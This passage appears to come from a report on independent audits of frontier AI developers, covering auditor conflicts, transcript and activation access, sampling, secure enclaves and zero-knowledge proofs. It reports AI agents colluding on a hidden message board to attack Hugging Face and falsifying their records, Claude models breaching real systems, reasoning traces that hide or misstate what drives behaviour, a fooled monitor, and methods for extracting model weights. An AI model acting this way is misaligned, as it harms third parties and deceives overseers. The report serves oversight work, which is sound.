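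Certification creates a different incentive, because a certifier earns repeat fees from clients that pass. One new service combines AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, with a conventional security examination and retests the agents every quarter. Frequent retesting is good practice for software that changes, but each retest gives the provider another reason to keep the client. A certifier should publish how many applicants fail or withdraw, because a certificate carries little information if nobody ever fails.

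### What distance costs

The strictest version of these rules would exclude many people who know how to do the work. Former employees of a developer know which logs exist, which internal test results to distrust and whom to ask. A four-year exclusion would keep them out until much of that knowledge was obsolete. Small organisations would also struggle to find staff with no ties to any developer.

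Separation from the developer can also reduce an auditor's access. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, notes that the auditor's relationship with the company affects what the auditor gets to see. As outsiders, the Hugging Face investigators could neither query the model involved nor directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. Developers make a related case for flexibility in when to use outside assessment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes such assessment in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) as something that firms use "where appropriate" to confirm their claims and supplement their expertise. That is reasonable for a company seeking technical advice, but it doesn't suit a public that wants to know whether to believe the company, because the company would decide when a check is appropriate.

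When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write clinical guidelines, a panel member with ties to an affected company may join the discussion but not vote on the relevant recommendations. An audit team could likewise let a former employee explain the developer's systems and suggest where to look, while colleagues without such ties choose the tests and write the conclusions. The team would keep most of the expertise and lose only some flexibility in staffing.

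### Remedies and how far they have got

Developers and auditors have tried the remedies that need only a contract. Those that need a new institution are mostly still proposals.

| Remedy | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods | Part of OpenAI's protocols for its current assessors |
| Several auditors at one developer | In use at OpenAI and Anthropic |
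| Funding by donations | In use at METR |
| Review by people outside the on-site team | Possible by contract; not yet a standard requirement |
| A pooled fund that developers pay into | Proposed |
| Accreditation and inspection of auditors | Proposed; a few laws and bills take first steps |

Hiring several auditors helps less if they study different things. At OpenAI, Transluce is reviewing the company's own alignment tests, while Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Neither project repeats the other, so a mistake in one could go uncaught. A developer should let two teams work on the most important question separately and publish any disagreement, as the Forum's letter encourages. The teams should also use different AI reviewers, because even independent organisations could make the same mistake if they rely on the same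 model.

Auditors who work in a developer's offices for months may come to share its assumptions, or may like their hosts too much to embarrass them. An outside reviewer can check for this at less expense. This can be a colleague who has never visited the developer, who reads the draft and its evidence and asks what would have changed the conclusion. The auditor should obtain permission in the original contract for the reviewer to see the confidential material.

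Pooled funding would weaken the link between a developer and the auditor it pays. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. The pool would help only if the companies also gave up control over who receives the money. The Forum is an industry body, so a fund it ran could make auditors dependent on all the developers instead of one. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes that an independent clearinghouse handle accreditation and funding. This design looks better because it could also take the choice of auditor away from the developer.

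Accreditation could establish that an auditor is competent and follows its own rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a programme with several tiers and specialist endorsements, plus an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have relevant experience but also a stake in how the tiers are set. Governments have begun preparatory work. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* introduces a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on what to require of outside evaluators. California's register of auditors and the licences proposed in the FRONTIER Act would go further.

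Someone arranging an audit now can't wait for these institutions. The most valuable steps available are to have the developer's board or another body outside the team under review choose the auditor, give the auditor the final say over the report's text, and keep a set of tests that neither the developer nor its models have seen. A completed AEF-1 checklist is also worth attaching to the report, with added answers about recent jobs, job offers, competitors' stakes and every AI model that helped to review the evidence.

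## Read-only access to outputs and reasoning traces

The simplest thing a developer can share with an independent auditor is a record of what its models have done. For an AI agent, this record is a transcript containing its instructions, its reasoning trace, the commands it ran, their results and its final answer. An auditor with read-only access can search and read transcripts and copy agreed parts, but can't alter the transcripts or the model.

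To arrange read-only access, the developer and auditor first define which records the audit covers. The developer stores those records in an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes or deletions. The auditor then draws a sample. The developer removes personal data and supplies raw reasoning traces instead of summaries, and the system logs every view. A mistake at any step can leave the auditor with incomplete records that look complete.

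### Defining and fixing the records

The agreement should specify the dates, models and systems separately for test runs, training runs, and the company's own use of its models. Mistakes in defining which records to include are hard to spot because nobody sees the ones left out.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic later reported that this search had missed some transcripts, which its staff came across in August while collecting records for METR, and that they had found a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the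 9.2 million that this flagged. It found no other cases as serious.

The first search went wrong because its boundary depended on a mistaken belief about which tests could reach the internet. A safer boundary uses undisputed facts, such as every run that a given team started between two dates. The auditor can then compare the number of transcripts with a record kept for another purpose, such as bills for computing time, to check whether any runs that used computing time are missing a transcript. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving on-site auditors the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. This suggests another check, in which an employee runs the auditor's search on the company's own tools to see whether the counts match.

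To fix the records, the developer can chain them together with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. If $x_i$ is the $i$-th record and $H$ the hash function, the fingerprint of each entry is

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, x_i)$$

Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so changing an old record changes every later fingerprint. An auditor who receives the latest fingerprint before revealing any questions can recompute the chain afterwards. A mismatch shows that someone altered the records.

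An auditor can't use the chain to detect a record that never entered the log, or one that was false from the start. The log should open a numbered entry when each run begins, so that a run that crashes or loses its transcript leaves a visible gap. If privacy law later requires the developer to delete a text, the developer can keep its fingerprint so that the auditor can at least count the deletions.

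### Drawing the sample

The size of the auditor's random sample should depend on how rare a behaviour it needs to catch. If a share $p$ of transcripts shows some behaviour, a random transcript lacks it with probability $1-p$, and $n$ random transcripts all lack it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of drawing at least one that shows it is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

To make this chance 95%, the auditor must read $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$ transcripts, or roughly $3/p$. For a behaviour in 1% of transcripts, that is 299 transcripts. For 0.1% it is 2,995, and for 0.01% it is 29,956. These figures assume that the reader recognises the behaviour every time. At 0.1%, a reader who misses half the cases needs 5,990 transcripts instead of 2,995.

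The auditor should also sample each kind of record separately. If training runs make up 98% of the log, a single sample of 2,995 will contain only about 60 transcripts of other kinds. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of those other kinds of transcript, the sample has only a 45% chance of including it.

The formula also assumes that the log is complete, or that any missing records are missing at random. Often they won't be. Staff may stop a run as soon as they see it misbehave, and a system that saves transcripts only when runs finish would then lose exactly the ones the auditor most wants. If a share $m$ of all records is missing, along with a share $b$ of those that show the behaviour, the share that shows it among the remaining records is

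$$p' = \frac{p(1-b)}{1-m}$$

Suppose 10% of all transcripts are missing and the behaviour occurs in 0.1% of the full set. The auditor draws 2,995 of the remaining transcripts.

| Share of the relevant transcripts that is missing | Share of remaining transcripts that shows the behaviour | Chance of drawing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, as expected if records are missing at random | 0.1% | 95% |
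| 50% | 0.056% | 81% |
| 90% | 0.011% | 28% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

With 90% of the relevant transcripts missing, the auditor would need about 27,000 transcripts to get back to 95%. With all of them missing, no sample is large enough. The auditor can't tell from the sample which row applies, so it has to use some other source to estimate what share is missing.

### Preparing and viewing the transcripts

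The developer should remove personal data from the auditor's copy of the log and leave the original intact. It can replace each name or account with a consistent label, so that the auditor can still follow one person's requests. The main danger is removing too much. For example, Anthropic's wider search for internet access looked for public IP addresses and web addresses, which an automatic privacy filter might well delete. The auditor should get a count of the removals in each transcript and compare a few randomly chosen transcripts with the originals on the developer's premises.

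The auditor should get raw traces because a summary may leave out the line that matters. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that giving several outside testers direct access to GPT-5's reasoning let them identify cases of sandbagging or scheming that might show only in the trace. If a developer insists on summaries, the auditor can compare a random sample with the raw traces to check for distortions, such as a plan to mislead someone being summarized as "the model considered its options".

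A log of views is necessary because the auditor can leak records too, even through read-only access. METR (2026) treats hidden reasoning traces as sensitive data, one level below its most sensitive category. In May 2026, METR accidentally exposed a read-only query tool through its public transcript viewer. The tool normally returned public data, but a bug could give access to unpublished results, and METR had mistakenly stored some sensitive model data with them. Attackers already probing METR's systems tried the tool in passing. METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug, which a security researcher then reported.

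Someone also has to watch the log. In March, an attacker stole a METR key for publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice partly because its normal usage is also very high. It has since added spending alerts where it can and expanded its logging of database queries and model use.

A log of what the auditor views is also a problem for the auditor, because anyone who reads it can learn what the auditor suspects. The developer's security staff can keep the log, as long as the team under review can't read it.

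### The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in tested most of these steps under severe time pressure. Three researchers carried it out: Wijk and Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They describe their access in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, that about 700 had joined the attack, and that some had falsified small parts of their own records.

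No law required OpenAI to let them in. Goyal and colleagues note that the incident didn't trigger mandatory reporting, because California's SB 53 defines the incidents that developers must report narrowly. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions:

- Which models were involved, and what were they for?
- What instructions did the agents receive?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
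- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate?
- Did the test they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

Six of these resemble questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the one about the test. The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. Related behaviour in training since May and a continuing compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July fell outside the period.

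The original plan was for two days on site at the end of July. The researchers began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day. Most of the entries were fragments of files. Pieced together, the entries made up about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. In their first draft, the researchers wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the records were.

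On a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the researchers checked how much of the relevant activity their transcripts covered. Each message on the board should appear in the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They picked 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the attack, and traced only three of those 15 to their transcripts. With so few messages, that result is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the check with around 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. After allowing for missed matches, it estimated that the researchers had about 30% of the relevant activity.

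OpenAI had chosen those transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, it instead supplied all the transcripts from two models that dated from the incident and mentioned the main message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had, bringing their total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and another six to a likely author. They concluded that they had transcripts from nearly all the agents involved but only a bit over 90% of the activity, because many transcripts had gaps or ended early.

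The missing tenth, or slightly less, may not be random. Some of the gaps arose when an agent's computing environment reset, and the researchers saw weak evidence that the agents' own activity had caused some resets. The check also can't find agents that never posted on the board. The fuller records still changed the findings. The researchers didn't learn until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified some records. They estimate that this affects about 7% of the transcripts. The cases they found were small and obvious, but the researchers can't rule out subtler ones.

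The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In a test on times they already knew, the median error was 12 seconds, but a few estimates were off by hours. A log that recorded the time of each action would have made this work unnecessary.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The analysis used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript. At that rate, a sample of 2,995 would cost around $900,000, although most transcripts in an ordinary audit would be much shorter. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, more than the researchers could properly check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when making a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that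 didn't exist. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which could make deceptive behaviour sound innocent.

Sol had itself taken part in the incident and made up about 5% of the agents. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected that this method would fail completely if the models really were scheming together. The researchers noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but concede they might not have detected any.

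The researchers couldn't query the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it kept outsiders from rerunning it with different instructions to find out what had caused the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants in such cases: the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews, and searches of the training data for similar incidents. OpenAI provided interviews with nine researchers and, eventually, nearly complete transcripts, but not the research model or the training data.

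The investigation therefore gives good evidence about what the agents did and wrote, but much less about why they did it. METR's later agreement with Anthropic, which covers the four Claude incidents, has broader terms. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended, includes transcripts from outside the incident dates, and lets employees share confidential information.

### Whether traces reflect what drives the answer

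Transcripts contain the model's reasoning, but Anthropic's incidents show that it is risky to take that reasoning at face value as an explanation of the model's actions. In July the company stated that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its trace that the targets were simulated, during a test in which it was told that it had no internet access. Anthropic has since withdrawn that explanation.

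Its researchers first showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. In the original trace, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. The researchers then edited the transcript shortly before a harmful step and let the model continue. With stronger signs that the system was real, the model wrote that it might be real in 88% of continuations, up from about 11%. It went ahead with the step in about 45% of continuations, with or without the stronger signs. Only a blunt statement that the target was on the public internet made it abandon its original route.

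So the stated belief changed while the behaviour didn't, which suggests that the belief didn't drive the behaviour. Anthropic also found that a new automated monitor that reads reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's arguments that the environment was simulated. The company still trusts traces and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, since researchers have the most experience with them. But it corrected its mistake by running the model on edited transcripts, which an auditor with read-only access to records can't do. Such an auditor should report what the model wrote and did, and avoid claims about what it believed.

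Academic tests use similar edits. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers cut a trace short, added mistakes to it or reworded it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is wrong, the model probably wasn't relying on that reasoning. The results vary with the model and the task. One study that *Lie to Me* reviews found that three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason at length, but it tested only one kind of hint on one set of questions.

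A trace can also mislead auditors about when the model reached its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared the point at which a model's internal state settled on an answer with the point at which the trace reached it. Across nine open-weight models and seven sets of reasoning problems, the two often differed, most commonly because the model settled first and kept writing. An auditor who reads the late steps of such a trace as deliberation would be misreading it. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models, and the study's measure covers only the timing of the answer.

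Traces are still useful. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that the reasoning in a trace influences a model's output, but that models don't acknowledge this influence. Asking a model to explain its output afterwards is therefore a poor substitute for reading the original trace. Auditors also tend to quote single sentences from traces, a practice the research does little to support. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* points out that most tests of faithfulness evaluate a whole response or a whole model, and don't establish which step mattered.

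### Training pressure

Training can make traces less informative even if the developer doesn't intend it. A model penalised for suspicious reasoning may learn to leave that reasoning out of its traces, as happened when Baker and colleagues penalised signs of cheating. Other kinds of training can have a milder effect.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models were bad at shaping their traces on request. OpenAI found this reassuring because a model that can't control its trace will have trouble hiding anything in it. But in November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* found that this control can increase with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and with training on text that other models wrote. Better text prediction and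 some changes to a model's design also improve its ability to reason without written steps. OpenAI acknowledges that control over the trace and reasoning without written steps are both imperfect stand-ins for how well a monitor would do, but it expects traces to become harder to monitor as models improve.

British government researchers at UK AISI reached a similar view. The institute's May report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew partly on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might degrade. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the institute's December warning, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some properties that oversight depends on are weakening faster than they had expected.

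An auditor should therefore ask how the developer trained each model whose traces it reads, especially whether any reward or penalty depended on the content of the trace. If so, a trace without signs of misconduct is weak evidence of good behaviour. The auditor should then give more weight to the commands the agent ran and their results, or ask to read the model's activations, which a later section covers.

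### Why developers withhold traces

Developers' main commercial worry is that rivals will copy their models. Rivals can already train imitations on a model's answers alone, and raw traces would presumably make this easier. OpenAI let the Hugging Face investigators read every trace in their sample but, citing intellectual property, allowed only thirty raw excerpts in the public report, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. The investigators paraphrased some of the rest and marked the paraphrases.

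This is a fair compromise for publication, but it wouldn't justify withholding the traces from the auditor. Copying a model takes large amounts of text, so letting the auditor read the traces on the developer's premises, without bulk downloads, removes most of the risk. If an audit needs AI to read millions of tokens, that analysis can run there too.

Privacy is a better reason for caution with records of ordinary use. A trace may repeat what a user wrote or contain guesses about things the user never mentioned, such as an illness, and a filter that looks for names won't catch those guesses. Test runs with invented users mostly avoid this problem, so privacy gives a developer little reason to withhold those traces. For real conversations, the auditor can start with searches that return only counts, then read individual traces on site when the counts suggest a problem.

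## Read-only access to activations and weights

An auditor can study a model's activations without holding its weights. The developer runs the auditor's inputs on its own servers and sends back the agreed activations. *Structured access* (2022) suggested letting outside researchers inspect models this way, but left open how deeply they could look before learning enough to recreate the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports broad agreement among researchers that secure infrastructure can support deeper access, but it also describes a gap between what is possible and what anyone has implemented.

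### An inspection interface, step by step

Suppose an auditor wants to train a lie detector on 3,000 transcripts, using the activations of one layer. The job could run like this:

1. The developer creates an account that can reach one named version of the model. Its permissions list the layers the auditor may read and the form in which the numbers may leave.
2. The auditor submits the transcripts, names a layer and asks for its average over all the tokens in each transcript.
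3. The server compares the request with the permissions and the auditor's remaining allowance, and rejects anything outside them.
4. The model processes each transcript. A hook, which is a short piece of code attached to the chosen layer, copies that layer's output.
5. The server averages the copied numbers and deletes the originals.
6. A separate program checks the type and size of the result, logs the release and sends the file.

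Much of the software already exists. The standard version of vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models, gives little access to their internal states (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *vLLM Hook v1*). The paper's plug-in adds that access, and so does *vLLM-Lens*, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute. In its developers' tests on a single GPU, the type of chip that runs large models, vLLM-Lens was 8 to 44 times faster than the alternatives. But it can also steer a model by altering its activations, so to keep access read-only, the model's developer has to block the steering functions for the auditor's account.

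For the lie-detection job, reasonable settings might be:

| Setting | Starting point |
|---|---|
| Reading | The state between layers, at up to five layers, averaged over each transcript |
| Changing | No fine-tuning, no steering, no overwriting of activations |
| Rate | 5,000 transcripts a day |
| Data out | 100 MB for the whole audit, with more on request |
| Log | Time, account, model version, layers, size of the result, and a fingerprint of each input |
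| Expiry | A new key every day; the account closes by itself on the last agreed day |

Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, which other industries already use for auditors. An attacker used METR's stolen key for three weeks, which shows why access should be short-lived. The log stores fingerprints of the auditor's inputs because the full inputs would reveal the auditor's tests to the developer. If they later disagree about what the auditor ran, the auditor can produce the input and anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint.

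### How much data has to leave

At two bytes a number, one token's activations in Llama-3.1-70B, with its 80 layers of 8,192 numbers each, take up

$$80 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \approx 1.3 \text{ MB}$$

A 1,000-token transcript therefore produces 1.3 GB of activations. The weights take up 140 GB, so the full activations for about 107 such transcripts are as large as the model, which is far more than most audits need.

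| What the auditor receives | One 1,000-token transcript | 3,000 transcripts | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, averaged | 16 KB | 49 MB | 0.035% |
| All layers, averaged | 1.3 MB | 3.9 GB | 2.8% |
| One layer, every token | 16 MB | 49 GB | 35% |
| All layers, every token | 1.3 GB | 3.9 TB | 28 times as large |

In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, lie detectors got most of their benefit from a single layer. An auditor could run a similar test twice within a limit of 100 MB. A thief held to the same limit would get less than 0.1% of the weights, or less than 0.3% after compressing them to four bits each. The developer should set the limit for the whole audit, because 100 MB a day adds up to 2 GB over 20 working days.

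Size limits work even better for larger models, because the number of weights grows roughly with the square of a model's width, while the activations for each token grow only in proportion to the width.

However, if a model lies in only ten tokens out of 1,000, averaging over all of them may hide the signal. Once the auditor has a trained probe, the server can run it on every token and return only the scores. At two bytes a score, that is 6 MB for all 3,000 transcripts, and the auditor can see where in each transcript the signal appears. An access request should therefore specify the layers, the positions and any averaging, since a request for "activations" could mean 49 MB or 3.9 TB.

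### What the numbers can give away

A size limit doesn't stop every leak. Much of a layer's computation is multiplying a list of numbers $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$. Suppose $W$ is a square matrix of width 8,192. If an interface returned both $x$ and $Wx$, an auditor could collect 8,192 independent pairs and solve for $W$, apart from rounding errors. Nine transcripts of 1,000 tokens could supply those pairs, which would take up about 270 MB, only twice the size of the matrix.

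This danger is why Casper and colleagues warn that some numbers derived from the weights are riskier to share than a few of the weights themselves. An interface should therefore return the state between layers, after several matrices and non-linear steps have acted on it. Reconstructing the weights from that state is much harder, but the developer can't assume it is impossible.

Logits leak for a similar reason. The model computes them from its last hidden vector $h$, which has $d$ numbers:

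$$z = W h$$

Llama-3.1-70B has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so $z$ has about 128,000 entries, but they all depend on the 8,192 numbers in $h$. An outsider can find the model's width, the number of entries in $h$, by collecting logit vectors for many different prompts and counting how many it takes before every new one is a weighted sum of the earlier ones. For this model, the count is 8,192.

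Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method on commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). For less than $20 in queries, they found the widths of two small OpenAI models and recovered their final weight matrices, up to a change of coordinates. OpenAI and Google then changed their public interfaces. In 2025, Murtaza Nazir and colleagues used the same linear structure to compress a model's token probabilities, which they then used to recover hidden prompts. In one test, this raised the share of prompts recovered exactly from 17% to 60%.

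The simplest defence is to return scores only for a fixed list of tokens. With 100 tokens, an outsider using this method can find at most 100 independent directions, far too few to reveal a width of 8,192. Rounding the scores or adding noise also makes the width harder to determine, but it makes the auditor's measurements less precise. Limiting the number of queries helps too, as long as one person can't avoid the limit by opening several accounts.

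None of this hides the width from an auditor who receives raw activations, because the width is the length of the list. A developer that wants to keep the width secret has to run the auditor's probe on its own server and return only the scores. That seems excessive for most audits, since a confidentiality agreement can cover the width.

Weights need tighter rules than activations, but an auditor can learn something about them without receiving a copy. For example, the server could compare two checkpoints and report how much each layer changed, which would be 80 numbers for an 80-layer model. If the developer says it only adjusted the model's tone after the audit, large changes throughout the network would be a reason to repeat some tests.

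### The RUSI taskforce's risk ratings

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of these risks. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published it in May of that year. The paper draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, and Google supported the project. Its matrix separates reading a model's internals from changing them, unlike the access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed.

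| Risk | Querying the model | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Rebuilding its capabilities from know-how | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
| Tampering with the model | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Bypassing safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Use of the model to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
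| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts the audit | Medium | Not applicable | High |

A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that type of access. Hurel and colleagues conclude that changing internals is the riskiest type of access overall. They call the ratings indicative, and many of the threats are hypothetical.

The "high" rating for theft by reading needs careful interpretation because it covers activations, weights and details of the model's design together. A 49 MB file of averaged activations therefore gets the same rating as a 140 GB copy of the model. One of the report's examples of accidental exposure is LLaMA. Meta gave its weights to approved researchers in 2023, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. This is a good argument against handing out weights, but it is weak evidence about the risk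 of an interface that returns averages. The matrix also treats lingering access as irrelevant to reading, which is odd because an account that stays open after an audit can keep returning activations.

The report's list of controls is more directly useful. It makes developers responsible for the technical controls, including interfaces limited to a defined task, environments that block exports, and credentials that expire automatically. Developers and auditors share the contractual ones, such as rules on destroying data and reporting breaches. The report also recommends that developers review the pattern of an auditor's queries, which could catch someone collecting thousands of logit vectors. The team under review shouldn't see the results, just as it shouldn't see the log of what an auditor views.

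### Secure enclaves

An inspection interface leaves the auditor's tests on the developer's machines. A secure enclave, which is a protected environment inside a processor, can hide the tests from the developer and the weights from the auditor. It encrypts everything it holds in memory so that the computer's owner can't read it.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two parties who don't trust each other can share an enclave. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. When the enclave starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of the software being loaded and signs that fingerprint, producing a statement called an attestation. Each party checks that the fingerprint matches the software it agreed to, and only then sends in its weights or tests. The enclave runs the agreed computation and releases the agreed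 result. Whoever set up the enclave can turn it off, but has no other special power over it.

Either party may also want to hide some of its code from the other. The enclave can allow this if the hidden code uses only approved operations, none of which can send data out. The other party can then know that the code won't leak its secrets without reading every line.

In an early, low-stakes trial in 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to test GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. The set-up could keep the researchers' data private but not their code, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

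In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such test with real secrets on both sides. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small proprietary model, ran in an enclave on Google's cloud and answered prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Staff at AVERI, an auditing research institute, decrypted the answers and judged them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also tested the model with its own private prompts. The pilot is evidence that the procedure works, but the technical report gives no scores, so readers can't use it to judge how safe the model is.

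Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote in their announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." The technical report supports a weaker claim. The team couldn't replace all of Google's proprietary code with operations from the approved list, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google had checked. Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical copy. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

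An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't work together against them, but in the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the developer under review. Running the same test on another company's cloud would make the separation more convincing, though Google would then have to trust a competitor with its weights.

Enclaves can also be vulnerable to physical attacks. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency, warns of limits in current mechanisms and remaining risks for users. Also in 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they attached a device to a server's memory and extracted secret keys, including keys that Intel chips use for attestation. Someone with such a key could fake an attestation. An auditor should therefore ask who can physically reach the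 server as well as which software it runs.

### Activations from inside an enclave

The Gemini pilot released only the model's answers. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tested whether an enclave can release activations as well. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the test in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. It ran on an enclave service sold by their company, Tinfoil. The test used vLLM-Lens to capture activations from GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight GPUs. Anyone can download GLM-5.1, so no developer's secrets were at risk.

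The enclave slowed the work by 33% to 38%, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary use. Normally the central processor records the whole sequence of instructions for producing a token, and the GPU replays it. A hook runs separate code at each layer, which a replay would skip, so the two chips have to exchange messages at every step. The enclave encrypts these messages, which adds a delay each time.

Those percentages leave out the time added by capturing activations. In the most detailed timings that McCann-Sayles and Verma give, ordinary use took 0.445 seconds and capturing activations took 1.567 seconds, both outside an enclave. Capturing them inside an enclave took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long as ordinary use. That delay matters little for a few thousand transcripts, but it would be a serious problem for an auditor who wanted to monitor everything a company's agents do.

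An auditor may be able to avoid much of the delay by studying finished transcripts, because a model can process many tokens of existing text at a time but generates new text token by token. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* explains that the company did not use recorded instructions because they mostly help when a model is generating text. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) found that an enclave added less than 1% to response times for a 32-billion-parameter model with long inputs.

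*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that releases analytical signals but no raw weights, with controls on everything that leaves the enclave. It judges the enclave technology ready for production, but says the interface still needs to be built and tested. The controls matter more in an enclave than elsewhere because the developer can't see the auditor's requests, and so can't spot a suspicious pattern in them.

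Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the hardware did, so money and computing time may not be the main obstacles. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that use the same software, and plans to use the results to develop voluntary standards. These standards could save each new pair of organisations from having to negotiate everything from scratch.

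### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The developer could use one to prove that a model with certain weights gave a certain result, while keeping the weights secret.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol for this. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of sealed fingerprint, for its weights and another for its training data, with a proof that training on that data produced those weights. When an auditor asks a question, such as how a particular probe scores the activations at layer 40, the developer computes the answer privately and publishes it with a proof that the computation was correct. The auditor would get the score and could be sure that nobody had altered the weights, the activations or the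 arithmetic.

A major advantage of the method is that the auditor doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer or a cloud company. But the developer runs the computation, so it learns what the auditor is asking. The protocol also reveals the model's architecture. A proof about committed weights doesn't show that customers are using the same weights, so that requires separate evidence.

Charnock and colleagues think such tools probably need to become more efficient on large computations before developers can rely on them at scale. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback, "if and when they mature". For an audit of a frontier model in the next year, an interface or an enclave is a better choice.

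### Simpler arrangements

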